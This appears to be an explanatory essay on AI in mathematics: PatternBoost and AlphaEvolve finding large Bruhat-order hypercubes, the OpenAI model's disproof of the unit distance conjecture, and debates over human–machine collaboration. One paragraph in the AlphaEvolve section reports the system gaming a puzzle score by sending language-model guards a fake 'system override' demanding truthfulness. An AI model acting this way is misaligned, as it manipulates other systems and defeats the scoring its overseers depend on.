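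The automatic search found an arrangement with ratio 20/13, about 1.54, and then stopped improving well before its time ran out. An expert suggested building the squares from a staircase pattern, and a search restricted to such arrangements reached 14/9, about 1.56. Ajwani and colleagues conclude that the program could not leave the region where it had started, however long it ran.

PatternBoost supplies an object, but a person chooses the question, the encoding, the score and the local search, and these choices can be difficult. For one problem about families of sets, Charton and colleagues had no obvious score, so they made one up from a structure theorem in earlier work and adjusted it until it worked reasonably well. *An AI enhanced approach to the tree unimodality conjecture* (2025) applied PatternBoost to trees and also needed its own encoding, score and local search. Axplorer handles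 the training, but users still have to program the object, the rules and the local search.

I think PatternBoost is now the easy-to-use tool Williamson wanted for some problems about graphs and grids, where a string of zeros and ones is a natural description and the score is quick to compute. For other problems, the experience of Ajwani and colleagues suggests that it still needs someone skilled to adjust it.

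Small specialised transformers are still useful despite large language models. In slides for a June 2026 talk, also titled *Axplorer*, Charton (2026) argues that language models have "a strong bias towards past research", whereas a model trained from scratch on one problem has no papers in its training data. Charton is promoting his own approach, but the 81-edge graph supports his argument because it has unusual corners that the established construction rules out.

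The main drawback is that PatternBoost produces single objects of a fixed size. A list of 81 edges in six dimensions gives no rule for constructing an example in seven, so someone has to find the pattern in it, as Wagner did with his path and star. DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve avoid part of this difficulty by searching for short programs that construct the object.

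## Finding large hypercubes with AlphaEvolve

Williamson used both programs on a question about the Bruhat graph. Ellenberg, Williamson and three colleagues ask how large a hypercube can occur among the permutations of n numbers. They require its corners to form a complete Bruhat interval, so that no other permutation lies between its bottom and top. In his 2026 notes, Williamson states the question more loosely, allowing any set of permutations if the edges among them form a hypercube.

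### What one can work out by hand

An easy way to build a hypercube is to pair off the numbers as 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, and decide separately for each pair whether to swap it. For n = 4 this gives 1234, 2134, 1243 and 2143, which form a square. Changing one decision takes a single swap, so in general the permutations form a hypercube with one dimension for each pair, which is n/2 dimensions, rounded down if n is odd.

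A hypercube of dimension d has 2^d corners, and there are only n! permutations, so d is at most log₂(n!), roughly n log₂ n. For n = 4 this limit is 4, and the interval from 1324 to 4231 reaches it. For n = 50 the lower bound is 25 and the upper bound is 214.

Taking the n − 1 swaps of neighbouring positions in a fixed order, and keeping or omitting each one, gives a larger hypercube than pairs do, with dimension n − 1. Nathan Reading, who seems to have been the first to pose the question, improved this in his thesis to n − 1 plus (n − 2)/2, rounded down, which is 73 for n = 50. But his bound still grows only in proportion to n, while the upper limit grows faster.

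Small cases suggest that large hypercubes are rare. Most small intervals are hypercubes, but in S_7 only 64 of the 313,063 intervals of length 9 are, and none of length 10 is. A hypercube of higher dimension would contain one of dimension 10, so the largest in S_7 has dimension 9, although S_7 has enough elements for one of dimension 12. Ellenberg and colleagues write that such data might lead one to guess that the dimension of the largest hypercube in S_n never grows faster than n.

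### Why the question matters

In his notes, Williamson asks readers to trust that the question is interesting, but the paper gives reasons. One comes from the 2021 formula for Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which builds intervals out of hypercubes. Experiments show that this often takes far fewer steps than the general method, and the efficiency is related to unexpectedly large hypercubes.

Another reason comes from geometry. Every Bruhat interval has an associated space, called its open Richardson variety. Mathematicians recently proved that these spaces have a cluster structure, which covers almost all of the space with coordinate systems and gives fixed rules for converting between them. Some coordinates, called frozen variables, appear in every system. There are roughly as many frozen variables as independent ways to rescale the space, and specialists at first thought there could be at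 most n − 1. When the interval is a hypercube, the number of frozen variables equals the hypercube's dimension, so a large hypercube gives a space that can be rescaled in far more independent ways than specialists expected.

The number of frozen variables also has a purely algebraic description as the d-invariant of the interval, which is the second coefficient of the R-polynomial without its minus sign. For a hypercube of dimension d, the R-polynomial is (q − 1)^d, which begins q^d − d·q^(d−1), so the d-invariant is d. Other intervals also have a d-invariant, and a short recursion computes it without listing the permutations between the two endpoints. The team therefore searched for two permutations with a large d-invariant, suspecting that the search would also produce large hypercubes.

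They had already found by hand a family of pairs with d-invariant 2n − 5 for odd n and 2n − 4 for even n. The exception is n = 6, where their exhaustive search shows that the largest value is 7. They wanted to know whether larger values were possible for other n.

### Searching among programs

For n = 50 there are about 10^129 pairs of permutations, so trying them all is hopeless. FunSearch, which DeepMind developed in 2023, looks instead for a short Python program whose output is a good pair. It works roughly like this:

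1. Start with many copies of a simple program. Here it returned the identity permutation twice.
2. Run every program, compute the d-invariant of its output, and discard programs that do not return permutations.
3. Keep the few programs with the highest scores.
4. Show some of these to a language model and ask it for similar programs that might do better.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new programs.

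The code that computes the score never changes, so the language model cannot raise a score except by writing a program with better output.

One advantage of searching among programs is that highly structured objects can often be described by short programs, while the messy objects on which ordinary local search gets stuck usually cannot. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that this steers the search towards simple and elegant solutions. Another advantage is that a program can take n as its input, so a good one may work for untested sizes.

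The difficult step is moving from one program to a similar one. Changing a random character of Python usually breaks the program, but a language model can rewrite a loop or change a starting value and still produce code that runs. This requires no knowledge of Kazhdan–Lusztig theory. Williamson says that most current uses of language models in mathematics work differently, but he likes this example because one can see exactly what the model contributes.

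### What FunSearch found

The team ran FunSearch with a small Mistral model because it was cheap, and spent about 10 dollars in total. Within half an hour, FunSearch was finding programs whose d-invariant was 2n minus a constant for many n, even when it had trained on only one n. This is unusual, since programs that FunSearch evolves for one size tend to do badly on others.

One program, trained on n = 11, reached 17, which is 2n − 5, but it reached only 13 for n = 13. A new run that started from this program soon reached 21 for n = 13, again 2n − 5, by changing one starting value from n/3 to n/4, both rounded down. The starting value was therefore 3 in both successful cases. The team tried other values by hand and found that 3 always seemed to be best. With the value fixed at 3, the program gave 2n − 5 for every n they tested.

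Williamson writes in his notes that FunSearch found hypercubes of much larger dimension than the team expected. The paper's figures are less impressive. After it was corrected by hand, the program matched the team's own examples for odd n and fell one dimension short for even n.

### What AlphaEvolve found overnight

They then turned to an internal version of AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. FunSearch evolves a single function of up to about 20 lines and may need millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines, usually needs only thousands of samples, and benefits from stronger models. Its prompts can also contain much more advice. The prompt for this problem gave the known values 2n − 5 and 2n − 4 and asked for a general construction instead of a search. It ended with "You got this! I believe in you!!!", though nobody tested whether the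 encouragement helped.

The score was the average d-invariant over all n from 10 to 50, so a program that was good for only one size would score badly. After several hours, AlphaEvolve had exceeded 2n − 5 for most n, but the values still grew like 2n. The team left it running overnight, and by morning it had found a program whose values grew faster than linearly in n.

The run tested between 3,000 and 5,000 programs, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model calls would have cost only about $70 at public prices, though Thomas describes this work as calling on significant resources. Most mathematicians, however, lacked access to AlphaEvolve.

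The team noticed that the d-invariant the program achieved, α(n), satisfies α(2n) = 2α(n) + n. Starting from α(1) = 0, this gives α(2) = 1, α(4) = 2 + 2 = 4 and α(8) = 8 + 4 = 12. The table compares these values with the other bounds.

| n | Separate pairs | Reading's bound | 2n − 4 | AlphaEvolve's pattern | Limit from counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
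| 16 | 8 | 22 | 28 | 32 | 44 |
| 32 | 16 | 46 | 60 | 80 | 117 |

For n = 4 and n = 8, the new values are no better than 2n − 4, and 16 is the first power of 2 where they differ. The team could search exhaustively only up to n = 7, so nothing in the small cases would have made them doubt their formula.

### From the program to a theorem

The winning program was long, and most of it did nothing useful. It contained an optimisation routine that almost never ran, and a search through many recursive constructions that always ended with the same one. The next stage took the team several days. Williamson compares it to decompiling, which means turning machine code back into something a person can read.

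For n = 2^m, the useful part of the program reverses binary digits. If we count positions and numbers from 0, the number at each position is that position written in binary with m digits and read backwards. For n = 8, position 3 is 011, which becomes 110, so the number there is 6. The whole permutation is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. This is the bottom of the interval, and the same list in reverse order is the top. For n = 4, counting from 1 again, the two permutations are 1324 and 4231, the ends of the surprising hypercube in S_4.

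That case shows why the construction works. The 16 permutations in the interval are exactly those with one of the numbers 1 and 2, and one of the numbers 3 and 4, in the first two positions. Ask four questions about such a permutation:

- Is the first number larger than the second?
- Is the third number larger than the fourth?
- Does 2 come before 1?
- Does 4 come before 3?

For 1324 every answer is no, and for 4231 every answer is yes. The answers determine the permutation. Suppose they are all no. The first number is smaller than the second, and exactly one of the two is 1 or 2, so the first number is 1 or 2. Since 1 comes before 2, the first number is 1. The other numbers follow by the same reasoning.

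A single swap can change any one answer. For instance, swapping 1 and 3 in 1324 gives 3124 and changes only the answer to the first question. Every combination of answers occurs, so each permutation corresponds to a subset of the four questions, and the edges are those of a four-dimensional hypercube.

For larger powers of 2, the permutation can be drawn on a grid with a column for each position and a row for each number. Each column has one mark, in the row of the number at that position. For n = 8, the grid can be divided into rectangles two columns wide and four rows high, or into rectangles four columns wide and two rows high. The permutation belongs to the interval if every rectangle of both shapes contains exactly one mark. Ellenberg and colleagues call such permutations dyadically well-distributed.

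There are now twelve questions. Four compare the numbers in neighbouring positions, and four ask which of two consecutive numbers comes first. The other four each concern half the positions and half the numbers. For example, exactly two of the first four positions hold numbers from 1 to 4, and one question is whether the larger of these two comes first. In general there are m types of question, with 2^(m−1) questions of each type.

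The theorem is that for n = 2^m the dyadically well-distributed permutations form a Bruhat interval that is a hypercube of dimension m·2^(m−1), or (n log₂ n)/2. To show that the interval contains no other permutations, the proof uses a test for the Bruhat order that counts the marks in rectangles at one corner of the grid. When the edges of such a rectangle line up with the edges of blocks, the bottom and top permutations of the interval have the same count, so every permutation between them has that count too. It follows that each of these permutations has one mark in each block.

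Since log₂(n!) is less than n log₂ n, the hypercube has more than half the largest conceivable dimension. Libedinsky, one of the five, calls the hypercubes optimal in the summary *A Massive hypercube hidden in the Bruhat Order, Found by AI* (2026), but the theorem shows only that their dimension is within a factor of 2 of the maximum.

Splitting the positions into blocks handles other values of n. For n = 50, blocks of 32, 16 and 2 give hypercubes of dimension 80, 32 and 1. The choices in different blocks are independent, so these combine into a hypercube of dimension 113. The separate pairs gave a dimension of 25, and the limit is 214.

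### What was new

The permutations were already known. Reading binary digits backwards produces the van der Corput sequence, a well-known way to spread points evenly over an interval. Dyadically well-distributed permutations correspond to evenly spread sets of points in a square, which people use for numerical integration, including in mathematical finance. Somebody had counted these sets, but apparently nobody had noticed that the permutations form an interval in the Bruhat order.

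The team searched AlphaEvolve's logs and found no mention of evenly spread points. They found references to reversing binary digits, and earlier programs that produced the right permutations when n was a power of 2. These programs did very badly for other n, so their average score was low and no later programs descended from them. The largest possible d-invariant never falls as n grows, so the team could have credited each program, at every n, with its best value up to that n. This would have rewarded the idea at once. AlphaEvolve happened to find it again later, in a program that also did well for other n.

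The mathematicians had come close to finding the hypercubes themselves. They already knew the pair that the program produced for n = 8, but they had not noticed its binary pattern. They also knew to look for hypercubes. When the R-polynomials for n = 8 and n = 16 turned out to be powers of q − 1, as they are for hypercubes, the team guessed the theorem and then proved it.

Elek (2026) has since given a new proof of the result in *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words*. He writes the top permutation as a shortest possible sequence of swaps of neighbouring entries, and calls the sequence magic if there is only one way to delete swaps from it and get the bottom permutation. The top permutation 4231 can be written as s₁s₃s₂s₁s₃, where s₁ swaps the first two positions, s₂ the middle two and s₃ the last two. The only way to get the bottom permutation 1324 is to keep s₂ and delete the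 rest. Keeping or deleting each of the other four swaps gives the 16 corners of the hypercube.

Elek conjectures that every hypercube interval has a magic sequence. He also reports that Gorsky, Kim and Sherman-Bennett answered a question from the original paper by showing that the symmetries of these open Richardson varieties extend to their closures.

### How often AlphaEvolve succeeds

In the abstract of his talk at the Newton Institute, Williamson counts programs such as AlphaEvolve among the tools that bring "a genuine paradigm shift" to mathematical experiments. In his notes, he cautions that AlphaEvolve does not perform as well in many other examples as it did on the hypercubes. He cites a study by Georgiev and colleagues, including Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, as evidence. Wagner also made essential contributions to the hypercube project.

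They tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36. That leaves 8 on which it did worse. Javier Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could probably have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas the team, often without being experts, needed a day or two for each.

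This is a good record, but it comes from problems that suited the method. In most of them, the goal is to find an object that makes some number as large or as small as possible. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve is probably the wrong tool when progress requires a new and deep idea. They did report every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly, so the count includes the failures.

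For most problems they used search mode, in which each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to search for an object instead of constructing one directly. This produces good records, but the programs are hard to interpret and the result is a single object, as with PatternBoost. They found the hypercubes using the more difficult generalizer mode, in which one program has to work for many sizes.

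Generalizer mode also had some success in the larger study. One problem concerns points in three dimensions whose coordinates are remainders modulo a prime p. A Kakeya set contains a line of such points in every direction, and the aim is to find a small one. When p leaves remainder 1 after division by 4, AlphaEvolve's construction has at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. For p = 5 this is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms, so the improvement is tiny. Google's reasoning system Deep Think then found a proof, and the program AlphaProof translated it into Lean. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

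Expert advice made a large difference. In a related problem, AlphaEvolve at first found only constructions far from the best known one. The team working on that problem then told it how small a set was possible, but not how to build one. It improved immediately and eventually found several constructions of about that size. They report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. The hypercube team were also experts and included the best known values in their prompt.

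AlphaEvolve can also exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one experiment it had to write questions for three guards in a logic puzzle, with cheap language models playing the guards. It soon found a strategy that should have won 110 dollars every time, but the guards misunderstood the questions, so it won only 83 dollars on average. After many attempts at clearer wording, it produced a message claiming that a system override required the guard to tell the truth, and this won 110 dollars every time. The d-invariant is safer as a score because the scoring code computes it exactly.

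Ellenberg and colleagues also point out that few people had worked on large d-invariants, whereas many of the problems in other studies had already received a great deal of attention. A record is easier to improve when few people have tried to beat it. The improvement was also unusual because it changed the rate of growth and came from a program that people could understand. FunSearch's best-known discovery is a record-sized set of points with eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line. Nobody has yet explained why that set is so large, and Ellenberg and colleagues think there may be no explanation.

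## Whether mathematicians and machines do best together

On 1 April 2026 Williamson spoke by video link at a workshop at the Isaac Newton Institute. According to Thomas, he said that around 80 per cent of his research now relates to AI in some way, and that mathematics is "entering the centaur phase", in which people and machines get the best results by working together.

Much of the change came from coding agents, which are language models that write a program, run it and correct it when it fails. Williamson includes these agents in the "genuine paradigm shift" he sees in AlphaEvolve, because they make it much easier to run experiments, draw the results and connect one system to another.

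Williamson expects people to remain essential because mathematics is more than proof. Thomas quotes him as saying that "asking the right question, or making the right definition" often matters as much as finding a proof. In his own projects, for example, people defined hypercube decompositions and decided what AlphaEvolve should search for.

His other reason comes from Terence Tao, who divides mathematical education into three stages. In the pre-rigorous stage, a student learns that a derivative is the slope of a curve. In the rigorous stage, the student learns the exact definition using limits. In the post-rigorous stage, an experienced mathematician thinks in slopes again, but can turn this intuition into a proof when necessary. Williamson says that people at this stage work by analogy and intuition and make mistakes, and that high-level mathematics depends on this. This describes how good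 mathematicians think, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn to think the same way or reach the same results by a different method.

### Centaurs in chess

Chess players call a person who plays with a computer's help a centaur, after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a chess program. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Their strength was knowing how to use the programs.

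The advantage did not last, because programs kept improving. By the late 2010s even a grandmaster could add very little to the best of them, and a player who overruled the program usually chose a worse move. People still play correspondence chess with computer help, taking days over each move, but at the highest level almost every game is a draw.

The centaur period in chess lasted perhaps twenty years, and Williamson's word "phase" allows for a similar ending in mathematics. The comparison is imperfect because chess has a fixed goal, whereas mathematicians also decide which questions to ask. But proving or disproving a famous conjecture is also a fixed goal, and seven weeks after his talk, OpenAI announced that one of its models had done this.

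### The unit distance conjecture

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

A better choice of distance gives more pairs. In a large grid of whole-number points, most points have eight others at distance √5, because one can move 1 step in one direction and 2 in the other. This makes about 4n pairs, and dividing all coordinates by √5 turns the distance into 1. At distance √65 most points have 16 such neighbours, since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², and at distance √1105 they have 32. Each new prime factor of the squared distance that leaves remainder 1 after division by 4 doubles the number of neighbours. But the grid has to be much wider than the distance, so each doubling requires far more points. Erdős obtained n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs this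 way, for some constant c. The term c/log log n shrinks towards 0 as n grows.

He conjectured that nobody could do substantially better. More precisely, for every ε > 0 the number of pairs should be less than n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the proof and published a simpler version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

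In the argument, the point (a, b) stands for the complex number a + bi. The prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1. Adding this number to any point moves it by exactly 1. More primes give more such steps, which is another way to see Erdős's construction.

The new construction enlarges the number system instead of using more primes. For example, one can add √5 and work with numbers a + b√5 + ci + di√5, where a, b, c and d are whole numbers. These numbers come arbitrarily close together in the plane, so a disc contains infinitely many of them. To select finitely many, one pairs each number with its conjugate, which has −√5 in place of √5. The pairs form a regular lattice in four dimensions. One takes the pairs that lie in a bounded region and keeps the first number of each.

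Larger systems work the same way, but with f complex numbers for each point instead of two. In a suitable system, a single prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors, and each pair gives its own choices for building a unit step. The number of steps can therefore grow like B^f, for some B greater than 1, while the number of points, n, grows like A^f. If A were 10^10 and B were 10, for example, each point would have about n^0.1 neighbours at distance 1, however large f became. The actual advantage is much smaller, partly because many steps lead out of the region.

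Another difficulty is that the factors of 101 are generally ideals, which are certain sets of numbers, rather than individual numbers, and only some combinations of them yield an actual unit step. The construction needs an infinite sequence of ever larger systems in which this loss stays limited. Number theorists have known how to build such sequences since the work of Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich in the 1960s.

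### What the model did alone and what people added

The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics or build a proof search around it. Researchers gave the model a collection of Erdős's problems. According to Alon and colleagues, it produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation. Sawin (2026) writes in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that Lijie Chen used the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the result.

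Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, had put the problem on a list of the top ten only a month before. He suspects that most people who worked on it were trying to prove the conjecture, because Erdős believed it. Another difficulty, according to Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, is that fixing a number system and taking ever more points from it gives a result no better than Erdős's, whichever system one chooses. That calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of larger systems. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample, but avoided systems of increasing size because they are hard to control and often lead nowhere.

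The nine mathematicians drew different conclusions about the model's ability. Arul Shankar considers it more than a helper and capable of "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they did studying the model's, but that nobody would have had a reason to assemble them. We can't test her first claim now that everyone knows the answer, but the second matters more, since choosing a direction that experts consider unpromising is part of the achievement. She also warns that a single success doesn't show how often models produce wrong proofs.

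Timothy Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this disproof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one would be to use a sequence of number systems of growing size while keeping the primes small. He guesses that the series is fairly short. Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related result, on the number of different distances among n points, would need a longer series. But he doesn't expect progress to stop, and thinks it will probably become very hard for people to compete with AI at solving problems.

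People improved the result within days. Sawin noticed that one prime is enough where the model had used several, and Victor Wang suggested a simpler sequence of number systems. The simplified proof gives a δ of about 6 × 10^−38. Sawin then reworked almost every step and raised δ to 0.014. With the smaller δ, the number of points n would need around 5 × 10^36 digits before n^δ reached 2. With Sawin's value, about 2 × 10^21 points are enough, ignoring constant factors.

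He told Gizmodo (*An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*) that he worked on the problem over the weekend after OpenAI's email and had decided by Monday to write a paper. By the time of the interview, others had raised the exponent in the lower bound from 1.014 to about 1.03. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, responded to the new interest by publishing his unfinished work, most of it from 2015 to 2021, on lowering the upper bound's exponent of 4/3. A large gap remains between the two bounds.

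Machines have also taken over some of the checking. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an AI system that translated the disproof into 14,831 lines of Lean. The translation assumes two earlier theorems, which people compared with their sources by hand.

I think this case counts against the centaur claim if the claim is about finding a proof. The model found the decisive idea without a mathematician's help, once somebody had given it the problem. The case supports the claim better if the claim also covers the work that followed, since Sawin's bound is much stronger than the model's and he could not have written his paper without the model's work. But a person improving a finished proof is different from the close collaboration that Williamson described in April.

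Williamson's own account has changed. In the notes he published in October, he no longer uses the word "centaur". He writes that language models have contributed to mathematics "either (largely) autonomously or through interaction with a mathematician". He also recalls that when he began preparing his congress lecture in early May, he still thought he needed several slides to persuade mathematicians that these models could sometimes be useful. He still strongly believes that human mathematics will "survive and flourish", but that could be true even if working with a person no longer improved a machine's results.

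### Tsimerman's forecast and the optimists

Tsimerman received a Fields Medal at the congress in July where Williamson gave his lecture, and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he said he felt confident AI would very shortly become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicted this would happen within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because he worries about preparing them for a career that may not exist.

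This does not strictly contradict Williamson's April claim, since a centaur phase could begin in 2026 and end in 2028. The word "currently" also limits the forecast. Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress, expects mathematicians to come up with new theories and frameworks while AI works out technical details. As AI improves, he says, "we'll redefine what are technical details".

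Jordan Ellenberg, Williamson's co-author on PatternBoost and the hypercubes, made a similar argument in a 2014 book. He wrote that once a laptop can do some piece of mathematics, people stop counting it as research and move on to something else. Moving on has worked so far because there was always something else that computers could not do. It would stop working if machines also became better at the new work.

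Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the congress, and many were optimistic, at least about the near future. Most of their examples are modest. The most common use was finding methods in unfamiliar areas of the literature. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez used ChatGPT to construct a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a simple rule, with properties he needed for a larger project. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, uses Codex to fill gaps in proofs, but decides the project's topic and methods beforehand. These are centaurs in Williamson's sense, and the examples show that such teams are useful, but not that they get the strongest results.

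The main disagreement is about the abilities Williamson based his argument on. Several of the mathematicians thought AI would not be good at building theories, which includes finding new definitions. Tsimerman replied that people had said AI would not be good at any mathematics, and later that it would not be good at research. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, thinks the evidence so far is consistent with either a ceiling on AI's abilities or continued improvement. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories, finding definitions and asking questions too.

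By late May, Sawin knew of no case in which someone had asked an AI to read the recent literature, choose its own problems and solve them with interesting results, though he thought it conceivable that this would happen soon. The unit distance problem came from a list that people had compiled, so it is weak evidence about a model's ability to ask good questions. Williamson's argument is strongest on this point, but it depends on something machines had not yet done in the spring of 2026, and his own projects show how quickly that can change.

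### Software, training and access

For Williamson's present way of working, three practical matters were important enough to list in the abstract of his talk.

The first is specialised software. Williamson calls its role essential and names linear programming solvers and the algebra systems SageMath, Magma and GAP. A linear programming solver finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity under constraints that involve only sums and fixed multiples. The fractional version of the problem about hitting squares with lines is a linear programming problem. GAP specialises in groups, such as the permutation groups in Williamson's work. A coding agent is far more useful when it can use these systems, because they calculate exactly where a language model might guess wrongly. SageMath and GAP are free, but Magma, which a group at Williamson's university develops, requires a licence.

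The second is training, since the work requires significantly different skills from those of a typical pure mathematician. Williamson sees this as a challenge for education at every level. He told Thomas that coding agents are amazing for people who already know roughly what they are doing, but that he does not think they help people who cannot code. He wants much more investment in teaching mathematicians to use them.

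One case suggests that less training may sometimes be enough. Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics and has not been to university, used ChatGPT to solve an Erdős problem about primitive sets (sets of whole numbers where none divides another). Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that the method surprised specialists. Price and his collaborator Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate, routinely give ChatGPT's proofs back to it and ask it to find the errors, until it reports none. But a chatbot is easier to use than a coding agent, and Price started with someone else's precise question. Running an experiment like the hypercube search also requires someone to write a correct score and understand the output.

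Training faces a second difficulty that better programming courses would not solve. Supervisors traditionally give graduate students manageable problems so that they learn to do research, and AI can increasingly solve these. A student who has AI solve such a problem misses the practice in research that it was meant to provide.

Williamson's third concern is access to models and computing power, where he sees a threat to "the fundamental democracy of mathematics". Traditionally, someone with a library and enough time could work on the same problems as a professor at a rich university. The evidence on how far this has changed is scattered. Neckrasov pays $200 a month for Codex, which is a lot for a student and unaffordable in many countries. But Price worked from home with a popular chatbot, and several of Williamson's own experiments were cheap.

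Besides money, access to companies' internal models is a barrier. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was internal to OpenAI, so outsiders could read its proof and an abridged record of its reasoning but could not give it their own problems. Sawin told Gizmodo that outsiders do not know how much computing power OpenAI used or how many problems it tried. Williamson's own research has benefited from the inequality he warns about. His hypercube team got its best result from an internal version of AlphaEvolve, which it could use because it worked with DeepMind.

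In his comments with Alon and colleagues, Wang raises the related question of whether mathematicians who put their work online for free also mean to give it to AI companies. The model probably drew on papers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. If the companies keep their best models to themselves, the exchange becomes rather one-sided.

The few proposals for widening access are modest. The organisers of First Proof, a test of AI on unpublished research problems, decided to concentrate on publicly accessible models. One organiser, Lauren Williams, told Castelvecchi that these are the ones most mathematicians can use. Testing these models helps people choose one but does not make any model cheaper. Williamson suggests more teaching, which would help people who have access to a good model but cannot yet use it well.

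In his own congress lecture, Tao urged mathematicians to decide for themselves where to use AI rather than let outsiders set the rules, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). Mathematicians can do this for their journals, degrees and conferences, but they have much less influence over who may use a company's unreleased model. Gaining more would probably require shared public computing or agreements with the companies.

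## Whether predicting the next word takes understanding

A general-purpose language model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and such models begin by learning to predict the next word of a text. Williamson spends the first half of his 2026 notes explaining how this works. He admits that two years earlier he still did not expect language models to give mathematicians useful answers. He now argues that a system cannot become very good at predicting text without some understanding.

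### Shannon's imitations of English

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wanted to know how efficiently a message can be transmitted. The more regular a message is, the more it can be compressed, so in 1948 he studied how regular English is by imitating it with 27 symbols, the letters and a space. Choosing every symbol with equal probability gave gibberish, and using the letter frequencies of English was only slightly better. He then made each letter depend on the one before it, and later on the two before it. Using the previous two produced strings like "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT", which readers can at least pronounce.

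He also tried whole words. To choose each next word, he opened a random book at a random page, read until he came across the current word, and wrote down the one after it. The result includes the phrase "FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER", but it makes sense for only a few words at a time.

Counting longer sequences soon becomes impractical. There are only 27³ = 19,683 sequences of three symbols, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^14 sequences of three words and 3 × 10^23 of five. Even the internet contains only a tiny part of these. When Williamson wrote his notes, Google found no page with the words "tickled an echidna". Counts alone would give this phrase a probability of zero, though any English speaker understands it. Counting was still useful in older translation software, and one collection from 2006 gives frequencies for over a billion five-word sequences. But a good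 predictor must also assign sensible probabilities to sequences that nobody has written before.

### Transformers and their loss

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, "echidna" might become "ech", "id" and "na". Next-token prediction means giving a probability to every possible next token, based on all the tokens so far.

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of blocks, each a fairly simple neural network that updates them using the vectors at earlier positions. The last step converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the token that follows. Williamson suggests thinking of a transformer as a family of predictors, with each setting of the parameters giving one predictor. With random parameters, the predictor assigns all tokens about the same probability.

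During training, the transformer predicts the next token at every position in a text at once. The product of the probabilities it gives the actual tokens is the probability it gives the whole text. The loss is the negative logarithm of this product, averaged over many texts. Here it is easier to also divide by the number of tokens.

Suppose there are only three tokens, A, B and C. In real text, half of all tokens are A and a quarter each are B and C, whatever came before. A model that uses these probabilities gives the text ABAC the probability 1/2 · 1/4 · 1/2 · 1/4 = 1/64. With logarithms to base 2, the four tokens contribute 1, 2, 1 and 2 to the loss, an average of 1.5. A model that gives every token probability 1/3 has a loss of about 1.58. If a model confuses A with C, giving A probability 1/4 and C probability 1/2, the tokens contribute 2, 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.75. This is worse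 than treating all tokens alike, because confident mistakes add a lot to the loss.

The value 1.5 is the entropy of this source, a measure of how unpredictable it is. No model can have a lower loss in the long run. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that any loss above the entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 only if the model's probabilities are right. For the model that confuses A with C, the divergence is 0.25. Training can lower a language model's loss only by reducing this divergence, because it cannot change the entropy of human writing.

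Williamson shows the progress of a small transformer trained on Shakespeare and prompted with "To be or not". After 200 steps of gradient descent, the output is nearly random. After 1,000 steps it contains many English words and a character's name, and after 2,400 steps it begins "To be or not to be some of you shall know". The sequence looks much like Shannon's.

### Scaling laws

The loss of a larger model is surprisingly predictable. Williamson gives the usual formula:

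L(N, D) = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

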